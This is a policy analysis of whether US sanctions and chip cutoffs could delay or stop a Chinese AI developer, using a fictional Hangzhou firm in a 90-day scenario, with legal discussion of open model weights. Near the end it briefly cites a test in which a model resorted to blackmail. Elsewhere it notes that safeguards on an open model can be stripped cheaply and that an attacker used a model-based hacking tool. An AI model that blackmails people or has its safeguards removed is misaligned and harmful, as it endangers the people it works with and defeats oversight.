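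The permit rule covers only chips that leave Malaysia, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Johor, which is a lawful and profitable business for Malaysia. The trade agreement could have gone further, but the US Supreme Court weakened it in February 2026 by striking down the emergency tariffs that had pushed Malaysia to sign. According to China's tariff commission, Washington has said it will replace those tariffs under another trade law, Section 301 (The Express Tribune's *China extends US trade truce by two months* (2026)), so countries that sell to the United States still have reason to be careful.

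In November 2026 the United States stopped relying on Malaysia's cooperation and began requiring US licenses for advanced chips sent there, with some exemptions. This gives Washington more influence over data centers than threatening their banks would, because data centers can change currencies much more easily than they can replace Nvidia.

The United Arab Emirates has moved closer to Washington. Its leading AI company, G42, sold its Chinese investments before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024. In January 2026 the country joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates supply chains for chips and AI.

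In August 2026, US Treasury officials accused Banque Misr UAE, a unit of an Egyptian state bank, of processing about $1.8 billion for 103 companies that may belong to Iran's shadow banking networks. A proposed rule would ban American banks from holding accounts for the unit and require them to keep its payments out of other foreign banks' US accounts, according to Orrick's *Operation Economic Outcast* (2026). The second requirement would make it harder for a larger bank to forward payments for the unit.

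### China's laws against foreign sanctions

China built most of its legal tools in 2020 and 2021 but left the most disruptive one unused for five years.

The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 lets the government freeze foreigners' property in China, bar them from entering and forbid Chinese companies from dealing with them. It also lets Chinese companies sue anyone who harms them by carrying out foreign sanctions. China created the Unreliable Entity List in 2020 to punish foreign companies that cut off Chinese ones without a commercial reason or damage China's interests. Listed companies may lose the right to trade with China or invest there.

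A third set of rules, from January 2021, lets the commerce ministry forbid compliance with particular foreign sanctions. The ministry issued its first order under these rules on May 2, 2026, covering the sanctions on the five refiners. According to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026), the order binds Chinese people and companies, foreigners in China and the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies. They may not freeze a refiner's assets, stop supplying it or refuse its business solely to comply with the American sanctions, according to the law firm King & Wood Mallesons in CTILS's *China Continues to Develop its Anti-sanctions Toolkit and Put Them into Action* (2026). The ministry can fine violators or grant exemptions.

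If the ministry issued a similar order for Redpine, the Shanghai subsidiary of an American bank could not obey both governments. A Malaysian bank with no business in China could ignore the Chinese order, so it would probably still drop Redpine.

Foreign banks already face lawsuits in China. In July 2023, Haiyue Energy, a Chinese state-controlled company, tried to send about $40 million to a Hong Kong oil trader through two American banks, which never completed the transfers. Seven months later, OFAC blocked the trader as an alleged front for Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Haiyue sued the banks' Chinese subsidiaries in Beijing and Shanghai in early 2026, and both courts accepted the cases, according to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026). If Haiyue wins, an American bank that freezes Redpine's money in New York could be ordered to pay compensation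 by a Chinese court.

In April 2026, China's cabinet added two regulations. One lets officials investigate foreign companies that stop doing business with Chinese ones in violation of "normal market principles", which could cover a supplier that drops an AI developer out of caution. The other lets China forbid cooperation with foreign legal measures more broadly. Within a month, the justice ministry used it against a European Union subsidy investigation of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners.

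### How often China uses its lists

WilmerHale's *China Tightens Sanctions and Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire* counts the parties that China added to its three main lists.

| List | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Foreign Sanctions List | 7 | 113 | 39 |
| Unreliable Entity List | 2 | 3 | 76 |
| Export control list | Not in use | Not in use | 82 |

Most of the companies on the first two lists make weapons and sell little or nothing to China, so WilmerHale calls the latest sanctions largely symbolic. China has usually listed an American group's defense subsidiary but not the parent company. In December 2025 it partly broke with this practice by listing "Boeing in St. Louis", where the company builds military aircraft.

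China aimed some listings more precisely. In October 2025, it put TechInsights, which had found TSMC's silicon inside a Huawei AI chip, on its Unreliable Entity List and barred Chinese organizations from giving the company information.

### Skydio's batteries and rare earths

Chinese sanctions can cut a company off from Chinese parts it depends on. China sanctioned Skydio, America's largest drone maker, in October 2024 after the company sold drones to Taiwan's fire service. Chinese officials then told Skydio's battery supplier to stop deliveries, according to the Financial Times.

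Skydio had moved its manufacturing out of China but still had no source of batteries outside the country. It limited customers, who included the US military and Ukraine, to one battery per drone and did not expect a new supplier until the following spring. Skydio survived, as ZTE did when it lost its American processors, but in both cases a single missing part could disrupt the whole business.

Rare earths let China do this to entire industries. In April 2025 it began requiring export licenses for several of these metals and the magnets made from them, and within weeks a magnet shortage forced Ford to close a Chicago plant for a week. Its October 2025 rules went much further, covering some goods made outside China that contained tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as American rules cover foreign-made chips. They also singled out advanced chips for extra scrutiny.

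Those rules came ten days after the BIS Affiliates Rule, and both governments suspended theirs in November.

### The truce until January 10, 2027

On November 9, 2026, the day before the truce was due to expire, China extended its side of the agreement until January 10, 2027. The extension keeps the October rare-earth controls suspended, along with controls on industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology (Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026)). It also suspends measures against 11 American companies on the Unreliable Entity List and 16 on the export control list, according to The Express Tribune. China listed all 27 in April 2025, so the extension does not cover the ten companies it targeted in June 2026.

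Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 and promised stable relations, but disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). BIS issued its rule on rented computing power the same day. Analysts named the new chip curbs among the threats to the truce (CNA, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026).

### Would retaliation make a block too costly?

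In October 2025, China threatened to restrict supplies that American factories could not replace, and Washington gave up a rule covering thousands of companies. This is the best evidence that China would retaliate against secondary sanctions. The delay in listing DeepSeek suggests that US officials have since avoided measures that might provoke Beijing.

Sanctioning a major Chinese bank could be worse still. Many American companies would be unable to pay Chinese factories, and shortages could raise the prices of goods from electronics to medicines, according to Deccan Herald. This makes the threat to sanction a bank like ICBC less credible than it looks, although ICBC reportedly pulled back from Russia anyway.

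Most of China's other responses have been mild. SHINE's *Ministry urges US to rescind sanctions on Chinese bank* reports that China answered the Kunlun sanctions with an official protest. When the European Union sanctioned two small Chinese banks in July 2025 for helping Russia, China sanctioned two small Lithuanian ones. Debevoise considers even the order on the refiners measured, because the ministry used its older and narrower rules. In October 2026, China promised "necessary measures" over Zhisuan and MiraclePlus. Three weeks later, it extended the truce.

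China seems to match its response to the size of the American measure. If so, Beijing would probably respond to a block on Moonshot by forbidding compliance and penalizing a few American companies. Blocking Alibaba would be much riskier, because so much of the Chinese economy depends on it. But China has shown restraint during a period when Washington avoided its most provocative options, so that record is a weak guide to what Beijing would do if OFAC blocked a national champion.

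The risk of retaliation also limits how much secondary sanctions could add to a block. Washington could probably deter Malaysian banks from dealing with Redpine with little risk to itself, but to make Redpine's own bank in Hangzhou drop the company, it might have to threaten a bank that American importers also need.

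## Can sanctions reach an AI model whose weights are already public?

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that when the US government restricted foreign access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic switched the model off for all its customers because it could not check every user's nationality. Moonshot could not switch off Kimi K3 in the same way, because copies of its published weights run on machines that Moonshot neither owns nor controls. If OFAC blocked Moonshot, American banks would freeze the company's money, but those copies would keep working.

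Users also adapt open-weight models, rename them and build them into other products without disclosing their origin, according to the joint report by the House Homeland Security and China committees. Removing the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model costs a few thousand dollars in computing power. The report also describes break-ins at several large South Korean financial institutions in the fall of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. No sanction on DeepSeek could have stopped the break-ins if the attacker ran a downloaded copy.

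US sanctions can still affect what Americans do with published weights, but the law behind most of them has an exception for information.

### The exemption for informational materials

IEEPA does not let the president "regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly" the import or export of informational materials, such as publications, films and photographs. Congress added this exemption in 1988, after the government seized magazines and books from embargoed countries and restricted how Americans could pay for materials from Cuba. In 1994 it added newer media such as CD-ROMs and extended the exemption to any "format or medium of transmission", as *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (Nichols, 2020) recounts.

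Treasury reads the exemption narrowly. Its rules, reproduced by FindLaw, exempt only works "fully created and in existence" when the deal takes place, and exclude substantial alterations, marketing services and advances for unfinished works. An American could therefore import a finished film from a blocked studio but could not pay an advance for the next one.

Courts tested the exemption in 2020, when Donald Trump tried to ban the Chinese apps TikTok and WeChat. WeChat users won first, in September, but on free-speech grounds, so their case offers little guidance on the exemption. Law Street Media's *Here We Go Again* reports that a court blocked at least part of the TikTok ban a week later. Two judges then explained how the exemption applied to the rest.

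Judge Wendy Beetlestone ruled for three TikTok creators on October 30, finding their videos "expressive and informative", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *TikTok Creators Win Injunction Halting Trump Administration TikTok Ban* (2021). The government argued that it was banning only deals between businesses, such as hosting and app-store distribution. Beetlestone replied that this argument ignored the word "indirectly", according to ASIL Insights (2021). She found it sufficient that the ban would have stopped more than 100 million Americans from exchanging videos on the app.

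When Judge Carl Nichols blocked the whole ban in December, he looked at the government's purpose. Officials had said they wanted to keep Americans' data out of China and Chinese propaganda out of America, and both aims concerned information. Nichols suggested that the government might be able to shut down the New York Times for smuggling drugs with its newspapers, but not in order to stop the news. He also thought Treasury's rule went too far, because banning a service such as marketing can indirectly control information.

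Both rulings were preliminary, and Joe Biden withdrew the TikTok order in 2021 before an appeals court could decide. Congress later passed a separate law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. The exemption limits the president's powers under IEEPA, but Congress can still pass a ban itself.

### Do model weights count as information?

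No court appears to have decided whether the exemption covers published weights. Its text favors covering them, since its list of examples is open-ended and the format does not matter. A published model is also a finished file that anyone can copy and study. *OFAC russia FAQ 503*, a practitioner's commentary, notes that software outside US export controls can qualify for the exemption. Published weights have generally been outside those controls. Even the January 2025 export rule on model weights, which BIS soon dropped, exempted published weights, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

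The government could reply that weights are closer to a machine than to a book, because a model that can break into a bank's computers is useful mainly for what it does. People read, watch or listen to nearly everything on the list, but nobody reads the numbers in K3's weights. In 2000, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that reasoning fits weights poorly.

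The argument that IEEPA exempts published weights is probably the stronger one, because Congress wrote the exemption broadly and deliberately included new media. But much would depend on why the government acted. If Treasury blocked Moonshot for stealing American technology, a judge who followed Nichols might treat any effect on K3's users as incidental. A ban aimed at the model's political content would be much easier to challenge. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, which argues for tougher action against Chinese developers, criticizes their models for denying the Tiananmen Square massacre. Faulty code would be a safer legal ground than propaganda, and the paper also cites a finding by the security firm CrowdStrike that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with severe security flaws up to 50 percent more often when prompts touched on topics sensitive to Beijing.

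#### Does the exemption limit PAIPA?

IEEPA's exemption for informational materials probably limits an asset freeze under PAIPA, the trade-secrets act used against Zhisuan. PAIPA directs the president to block property "pursuant to" IEEPA, using powers from the same section that contains the exemption. PAIPA's own exceptions cover imported goods but not informational materials, so the government could argue that Congress left informational materials out on purpose. But because the blocking power comes from IEEPA, IEEPA's limits presumably still apply.

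The government has a stronger argument for PAIPA's separate ban on bank transfers, which the act does not tie to IEEPA in the same way. But that ban would have little effect on someone who downloads a model for free.

Treasury's cyber sanctions rules have a similar gap, because the exempt transactions OFAC listed in 2022 include personal communications but not informational materials. A regulation cannot remove a limit that Congress wrote into the statute, but a cautious company might not want to risk a legal dispute over it.

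### Tornado Cash

Treasury has already tried to sanction software that its creators could no longer control. In August 2022, OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that pool many people's cryptocurrency. Users can withdraw the amount they deposited to a new address, which hides where the money came from. North Korean hackers had laundered stolen funds this way.

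Tornado Cash's developers had permanently given up control of at least 20 of the programs in 2020. Six users sued Treasury and won on appeal in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (5th Cir. 2024). IEEPA lets the president block property in which a foreigner has an interest. Judge Don Willett reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and nobody can own a program that nobody can change, remove or keep others from using. He also rejected Treasury's argument that the programs were contracts or services, because a contract needs a second party and a service needs human effort. Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the SDN List in March 2025.

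Downloaded weights are similar in one way, because Moonshot cannot delete or alter other people's copies. But Moonshot has kept its legal rights. According to Just Security, K3's license requires any company that sells access to AI models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot first. That agreement is a two-party contract, and OFAC could block Moonshot's interest in it.

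Moonshot might also own a copyright in the weights, and Willett accepted that copyrights are property. Whether copyright covers weights is unsettled, because a computer sets the numbers and American copyright requires a human author. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT license, which allows almost any use without payment, so OFAC would have much less to block with R1.

The ruling therefore helps users of DeepSeek's models more than it helps a large company that wants to sell access to K3. It also binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

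Treasury's guidance on Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer, may be a useful precedent for AI models whose weights are public. While the mixer was under sanctions, Treasury told Americans that they could interact with its open-source code as long as they did not use it for transactions. GitHub had removed the code after Treasury imposed the sanctions, and restored it once Treasury published this guidance. If Treasury blocked an AI developer without explaining what people could do with its models, American websites might remove them too, even if the law did not require it.

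### What an American company could still do

Suppose Redpine AI, the fictional Hangzhou developer, publishes a model's weights on the same terms as K3, and OFAC then puts Redpine on the SDN List. The table shows how the rules would apply to the Ohio insurer that uses Redpine's software and to other American companies. Only a court or OFAC could settle the uncertain cases.

| Activity after the block | Lawful? | Reason |
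|---|---|---|
| Run weights downloaded earlier | Probably | The file already exists, and the user has no dealings with Redpine |
| Adapt a copy for its own use | Probably | Redpine gets nothing, though Treasury's exemption does not clearly cover alterations |
| Host the model for paying customers | Depends on the license | Safer if the host owes Redpine nothing; unlawful if it has to sign an agreement with Redpine |
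| Pay for Redpine's online service | No | The ban covers services from a blocked company |
| Use that service for free | Probably not | The ban does not depend on payment |
| Download an update that Redpine publishes for everyone | Unclear | The update is a finished file, but OFAC could call it part of a continuing service |
| Ask Redpine to fix a fault | No | Redpine would be doing new work for an American customer |
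| Contribute code to Redpine's project | No | The contributor would be providing a service to a blocked company |

Even after Hugging Face closed Redpine's account, other users could probably post copies of the model there.

In practice, a block on Moonshot would matter most for hosting. Few companies own enough chips to run a model as large as K3, so many would pay a cloud provider to run it for them. The big American providers are far above the license's $20 million threshold, so they would have to sign an agreement that the block would forbid without OFAC's permission. The block could therefore keep K3 off the largest American clouds while the insurer's own copy stayed legal.

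Future versions would be harder to use. An American company could keep running an old model for years, but it could not pay Redpine for support or commission improvements. Other developers could improve the model without Redpine, so the company would not necessarily have to keep using the old version.

### Proposals to ban Chinese open models

On July 20, 2026, four days after Moonshot unveiled K3, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. Its anonymous sources described four milder ideas that officials had considered in 2025:

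- adding several Chinese AI developers to the Entity List
- publishing a security advisory to discourage American companies from using their models
- an executive order allowing companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches
- Commerce Department rules against the models under its powers to protect technology supply chains

Officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked all four. Some of those officials, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had since left, and K3 gave supporters of a ban a new argument. Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department responded to Axios.

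An Entity List entry probably would not cut off American access to the models without a license, although Axios wrote that it effectively would. Zhipu is on the list, and the American coding tools Cursor and Windsurf have both offered its models.

David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, accused the leading developers of closed models of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". One of Axios' sources said those companies or their allies had brought officials an idea for a ban every three to five months. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said he had not taken part in any such conversation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

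Within days, officials were defending open models while threatening developers that stole from American ones. Kratsios praised legitimate distillation, and Bessent added Entity List designations to his threat of sanctions, Axios reported. In August, the White House excluded open models from its voluntary AI framework, leaving its policy on Chinese open models unsettled, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). By mid-October, Washington was relying on technical defenses against distillation and on limits on government purchases, according to Zhou.

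American companies have practical reasons to oppose a ban. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen because it was good, fast and cheap. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* reports that Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, acknowledged building a product on a Moonshot model. The House committees questioned Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash in their investigation and found that replacing a model can take months. Their recommendations begin with building an American alternative and finding out where Chinese models are used.

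Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out that a ban would also be very hard to enforce against people who run copies privately. Large cloud providers are easier to police. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes testing Chinese models and then using the Commerce Department's supply-chain powers to stop American companies from hosting those that pose unacceptable risks. Commerce used these powers against Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024. But the powers rest on IEEPA, so a ban on hosting published weights could run into the same exemption as the TikTok ban did.

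Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* instead proposes that every model, American or Chinese, pass tests for cyberattack, bioweapon and loss-of-control risks before entering the US market. This requirement would not single out Chinese developers, and a new law could impose it without relying on IEEPA. It would still not remove the copies on private machines or in other countries.

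## Could sanctions stop a dangerous AI project in time?

Once a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights, nobody can recall every copy. Sanctions meant to prevent harm therefore have to work before the developer finishes the model, or at least before its release.

Officials could use sanctions to stop a training run, delay it, make the developer adopt better safeguards, or punish the developer afterwards as a warning to others. Punishment is the easiest, because a block costs a company money whenever officials impose it. To delay a run, officials have to take away something it needs, which mostly means chips. To stop it, they have to take away nearly all the chips, or persuade the developer or its government to give up.

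These aims can also conflict. A developer that expects to lose its chips in a month has a reason to skip safety tests and finish sooner.

### Ninety days in Hangzhou

Suppose US officials conclude on Monday, March 1, 2027 that Redpine AI, the invented Hangzhou developer, is three months from finishing a model that can attack power grids without human help. The scenario rests on these assumptions:

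- The officials are right, and the president signs a new order that day, since no existing program clearly fits. The order includes a threat to foreign banks.
- Redpine owns 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips in Hangzhou and rents another 5,000 at a data center in Johor, Malaysia, which has a BIS license to serve it.
- The remaining work divides evenly among all 15,000 chips.
- The Johor data center closes Redpine's account by day 30, because it fears for its own supply of chips.
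- Beijing wants the project to continue.

| | Day 1 (March 1) | Day 30 (March 30) | Day 90 (May 29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | American banks freeze Redpine's money; American customers, suppliers and staff must leave | Some foreign investors and partners have left too | Redpine has lost much of its foreign revenue |
| Secondary sanctions | Treasury warns foreign banks | Malaysian banks refuse Redpine's payments | Redpine pays through small banks and middlemen |
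| Computing cutoff | BIS revokes the data center's license | Redpine loses its 5,000 rented chips | Redpine is still looking for replacements |
| What continues | Training on all 15,000 chips | Training on 10,000 chips; Chinese cities offer money | Training on 10,000 chips |

With 90 days left on 15,000 chips, the run needs another 1.35 million chip-days. Redpine completes 450,000 of them by day 30. The rest takes longer on the chips it has left:

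900,000 ÷ 10,000 = 90 days

Redpine therefore finishes on day 120, at the end of June, and the sanctions have delayed it by 30 days. If the data center had closed the account on the first morning, the delay would have been 45 days.

Almost all of this delay comes from the computing cutoff. The block seriously damages Redpine's business, but for three months the company needs little more than electricity and staff, and it can pay for both in yuan. The block might even speed up the training slightly, because the chips that served American customers would be available for it.

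Assuming that the work is evenly divided makes the sanctions look more effective than they might be. If Redpine trains the model entirely in Hangzhou and uses Johor only for experiments, losing Johor might not delay the run. The 30-day deadline is plausible, given how quickly Chinese banks pulled back from Russia and ZTE came to a halt, but a Chinese-owned data center might ignore the sanctions.

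The most optimistic assumption is that the president signs immediately. DeepSeek's Entity List entry went unpublished for months after it was approved. Every week officials spent arguing about Redpine would use up a week of the 90 days.

### A developer in Paris

If Redpine were in Paris and rented its extra chips from an American cloud company, but nothing else changed, the cloud company would have to close Redpine's account on day 1. European banks would probably stop serving Redpine too. After the US imposed blocking sanctions on Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, in August 2025, he said that American companies closed his accounts and some European banks turned him away.

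Even so, the chips Redpine owns would keep running unless the French government stepped in. It could send inspectors to the data center and might be able to order a halt, which no American measure can do. If France agreed that the model was dangerous, sanctions would add little. If it disagreed, the United States would be punishing an ally's leading AI company based on intelligence it might not want to share, while American companies trained equally capable models.

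### A developer with no chips of its own

A computing cutoff works best against a Chinese developer that rents all its computing abroad. If Redpine had all 15,000 chips in Johor and lost them on day 30, training would stop that day with 60 days of work left. Moving to Chinese data centers might take six months, in which case Redpine would finish the model around day 270. Reuters' sources forecast a similar delay for Moonshot.

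Redpine would not lose the work it had already done. A half-trained model with 3 trillion parameters and the extra data needed to resume training would take up at most about 48 terabytes. Redpine could copy that to Hangzhou in about 11 hours over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, and it would probably keep a copy there anyway. If another data center resumed the training after a month, the project would be delayed by only that month.

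Congress is also trying to close this route by law. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill would let the Commerce Department require a license for Chinese companies to rent controlled chips in overseas data centers (Senator McCormick's office, 2025). In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three chip bills, including one on remote access, to the annual defense bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Congress had not yet passed the package.

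The Chip Security Act, another of the three, might matter more in an emergency. It would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped abroad. Officials have to find a cluster before they can cut it off, and a developer that rents through shell companies could go undetected for much of the 90 days.

### How often do sanctions work?

The best-known estimate of how often sanctions work comes from Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, whose book *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* counted successes in 40 of 115 cases between 1914 and 1990. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the government imposing sanctions got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and called 9 or more a success. Hufbauer explained in an essay for Cato Unbound that public approval at home did not count, so Ronald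 Reagan's symbolic sanctions after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983 got no credit for satisfying angry Americans.

The third edition, in 2007, covered 204 cases and again put the success rate at 34 percent. Sanctions achieved modest policy changes about half the time but major ones only about 30 percent. Giving up a leading AI model would be a major change for Beijing. The researchers also found that sanctions work better against friends than against enemies, which suggests they would have a better chance of working against the Paris developer.

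Robert Pape, a political scientist then at Dartmouth College, reexamined the 40 successes and accepted only five. He argued that military force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others, that the target had never made the concession in eight, that six were ordinary trade disputes, and that three were unclear. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud* summarizes his challenge to what had become the conventional view. Elliott replied that Pape's standard was too strict because it gave sanctions no credit when they worked alongside force. Pape defended his conclusion in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

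Pape's standard, under which less than 5 percent of sanctions succeed, is the right one for an official deciding whether sanctions alone could stop Redpine. Elliott's is fairer if sanctions are combined with computing cutoffs and diplomacy. Newer estimates of the success rate are closer to Elliott's. In the Global Sanctions Database, governments fully achieved 35 percent of their aims, according to The New York Times (2022). CNAS's *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019) puts the rate at about 40 percent for conventional trade and financial sanctions but only about 20 percent for most targeted ones.

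These figures are at best a rough guide to sanctions on companies, because they mostly describe sanctions on countries. Peksen (2019), in *When Do Imposed Economic Sanctions Work?*, notes that research centered on bargaining between states offers limited insight into measures against other targets. A company is easier to hurt than a country, but a Chinese developer may not be free to give in to US demands.

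### Threats

Threats of sanctions seem to work better than sanctions themselves. *Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes a dataset that includes sanctions that governments threatened but never imposed. According to Game Theory 101's *The TIES Database*, no sanctions followed in almost half of the cases with a threat. Some of those governments were bluffing, but in other cases the target gave in first. *Sanction threats* (Morgan, 2025) concludes that sanctions look much more useful once researchers count the threats.

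This suggests a selection effect. Targets that can be persuaded give in to the threat of sanctions, so governments mostly impose sanctions on targets that have already decided to endure them.

A private warning to Redpine in February would probably have a better chance of working than a block in March, especially if it asked for something specific, such as two months of outside testing before release. But a warning would also give Redpine time to move its money, copy its files and find other chips. Even a public threat can do little if it is vague. After Bessent's threat in July 2026, Moonshot reportedly kept distilling American models and only changed which ones it used.

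### Iran's centrifuges

Iran's nuclear program is the closest technical comparison, because it also depended on thousands of specialized machines that foreign governments tried to keep out of the country. These machines were centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to enrich it for reactor fuel or, at higher levels, for bombs. The counts below are rounded from International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reports, except the last, which is a rough estimate.

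| Date | Centrifuges installed | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2006 | 330 | UN Security Council imposes its first sanctions |
| November 2007 | 3,000 | Second round of UN sanctions in force |
| November 2009 | 8,700 | Third round in force |
| November 2012 | 13,200 | European oil embargo and US banking sanctions in force |
| November 2013 | 19,000 | Iran signs an interim deal |
| January 2016 | 6,100 | The 2015 nuclear deal takes effect |
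| Mid-2025 | 20,000 | Seven years after the US left the deal; Israel and the US bomb the main sites |

The number of centrifuges in Iran grew almost sixtyfold during the first seven years of UN sanctions, though in 2013 only about half of the installed centrifuges were running. Export controls on special steel and carbon fiber probably slowed Iran's work on faster centrifuges. The Stuxnet computer virus destroyed an estimated 1,000 centrifuges around the start of 2010, and Iran replaced them within a year.

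Sanctions did help produce the deal, after the embargo and banking measures had cut Iran's oil exports by about half. Washington also made a large concession by accepting that Iran could keep enriching some uranium. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) dates the discovery of the secret program to 2002, 13 years before the deal, whereas Redpine needs three months.

Iran also had no backer like China, and its oil was easy to embargo. The world knew how many centrifuges Iran had because IAEA inspectors counted them, but no one keeps a similar count of Redpine's chips.

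### Who wants to enforce AI limits with sanctions?

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group that believes superintelligence built with current methods would probably lead to catastrophe. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, a limit that many existing models exceed. If a country or company broke the rules, members would normally try trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans first, with sabotage or military strikes as a last resort. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) also lists sanctions among the ways to deal with violators.

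Under this treaty, China would help impose the sanctions. A rogue developer in Hangzhou would face action by Chinese banks and police, and a developer anywhere else would lose access to both the American and Chinese economies. These sanctions would be far stronger than anything Washington could impose alone. But the United States and China would run the treaty's council by unanimous consensus, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), so China could veto a finding against one of its own companies. The draft partly addresses this by letting a member act on credible evidence and face review afterwards. Members would also promise not to retaliate against such action, but read literally, the promise covers sabotage and strikes and not the sanctions that should come first.

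Writers on deterrence give sanctions much less weight. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that great powers will threaten to sabotage any rival project that endangers their survival. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the idea against critics. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates about a 25 percent chance that such threats or attacks would delay an American project by at least six months. He mentions sanctions only in an endnote, among pressures not directly related to AI. Sabotage could work within 90 days because it can reach the data center itself, but it risks war.

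American law and politics offer some support for economic pressure. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* counts IEEPA among the more promising existing powers but says a robust system would almost certainly need new legislation. According to congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026 would restrict exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable safety laws. This would put pressure on governments, which can stop a training run, as well as on companies.

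### The case against isolation

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued for strict chip controls before Congress. Describing a test in which a model resorted to blackmail, Clark (2025) said of such risks that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China". Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and benefits from those controls, but his point holds regardless, because American regulators have no authority in China.

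Opponents of isolation argue that because Washington can't regulate Redpine, it needs people in China who will talk to it. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the two governments' AI dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. A block on a leading developer could end that dialogue. In June 2023, China's defense minister, Li Shangfu, refused to meet his American counterpart, and Beijing cited the sanctions Washington had imposed on him in 2018. High-level military talks resumed only after Li had lost his job.

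A block would also forbid Americans from providing services to Redpine, including testing its safeguards. OFAC could allow safety work by issuing a general license on the same day, but Redpine or Beijing could still refuse the help.

The effect of sanctions on secrecy is harder to assess. Chinese developers publish a great deal about how they train their models. A blocked company might stop, and American officials would then know less about the models they fear most. Iran's nuclear program is weak evidence that sanctions cause secrecy. Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain while under sanctions, but it had hidden its first plant, at Natanz, before the UN imposed any.

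Sanctions seem to encourage self-reliance, as Huawei and Zhipu showed, and The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes the whole American effort to slow China down. Supporters of sanctions can fairly reply that new chip factories take years to build, so self-reliance would not help Redpine finish by May. But self-reliance would weaken the next cutoff, which is a reason to save this one for a real emergency.

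If the model could kill many people, stopping it would be well worth losing a dialogue for a year or two. But in the Hangzhou scenario, a block would delay the project by about a month. The case for a block is much stronger if officials have a plan for that month, such as patching the power grid's software or negotiating with Beijing, than if they only hope that Redpine will give up.

### Getting off the list

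Redpine could not end its sanctions the way Rusal did, because selling shares would not make its model safer. The treaty draft suggests better terms, under which a country that uses force must state publicly, as soon as security permits, what would make it stop. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended or the developer has verifiably surrendered or destroyed its chips. OFAC could likewise publish its conditions for lifting sanctions when it designates a company. Some conditions would be much easier to verify than others.

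| Condition | How outsiders could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the training run | Monitor what the chips are doing | Misses data centers that nobody has declared |
| Give up chips | Count them and record serial numbers | Redpine could rent or smuggle others |
| Add safeguards | Let outside testers try to break them | Redpine could show the testers a different version |
| Delete the model | Hardly any way | The finished weights fit on one hard drive |

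Iran's nuclear deal was easier to verify because uranium and centrifuges are physical objects. Inspectors could keep removed centrifuges in storage under seals and cameras, and Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad. Redpine could hand over 10,000 chips and still hide a copy of the model on a small drive.

Monitoring the chips is the most promising condition, but the technology is not ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes installing special hardware in data centers and building another data center that both countries have verified. Roughly, the hardware would record traces of what the chips computed, and the shared center would rerun samples of the work to check them against the traces, without revealing the model to either side. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* says research on such systems has begun and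 calls for many more teams. Scher concedes that inspectors would also struggle to tell dangerous AI work from harmless work.

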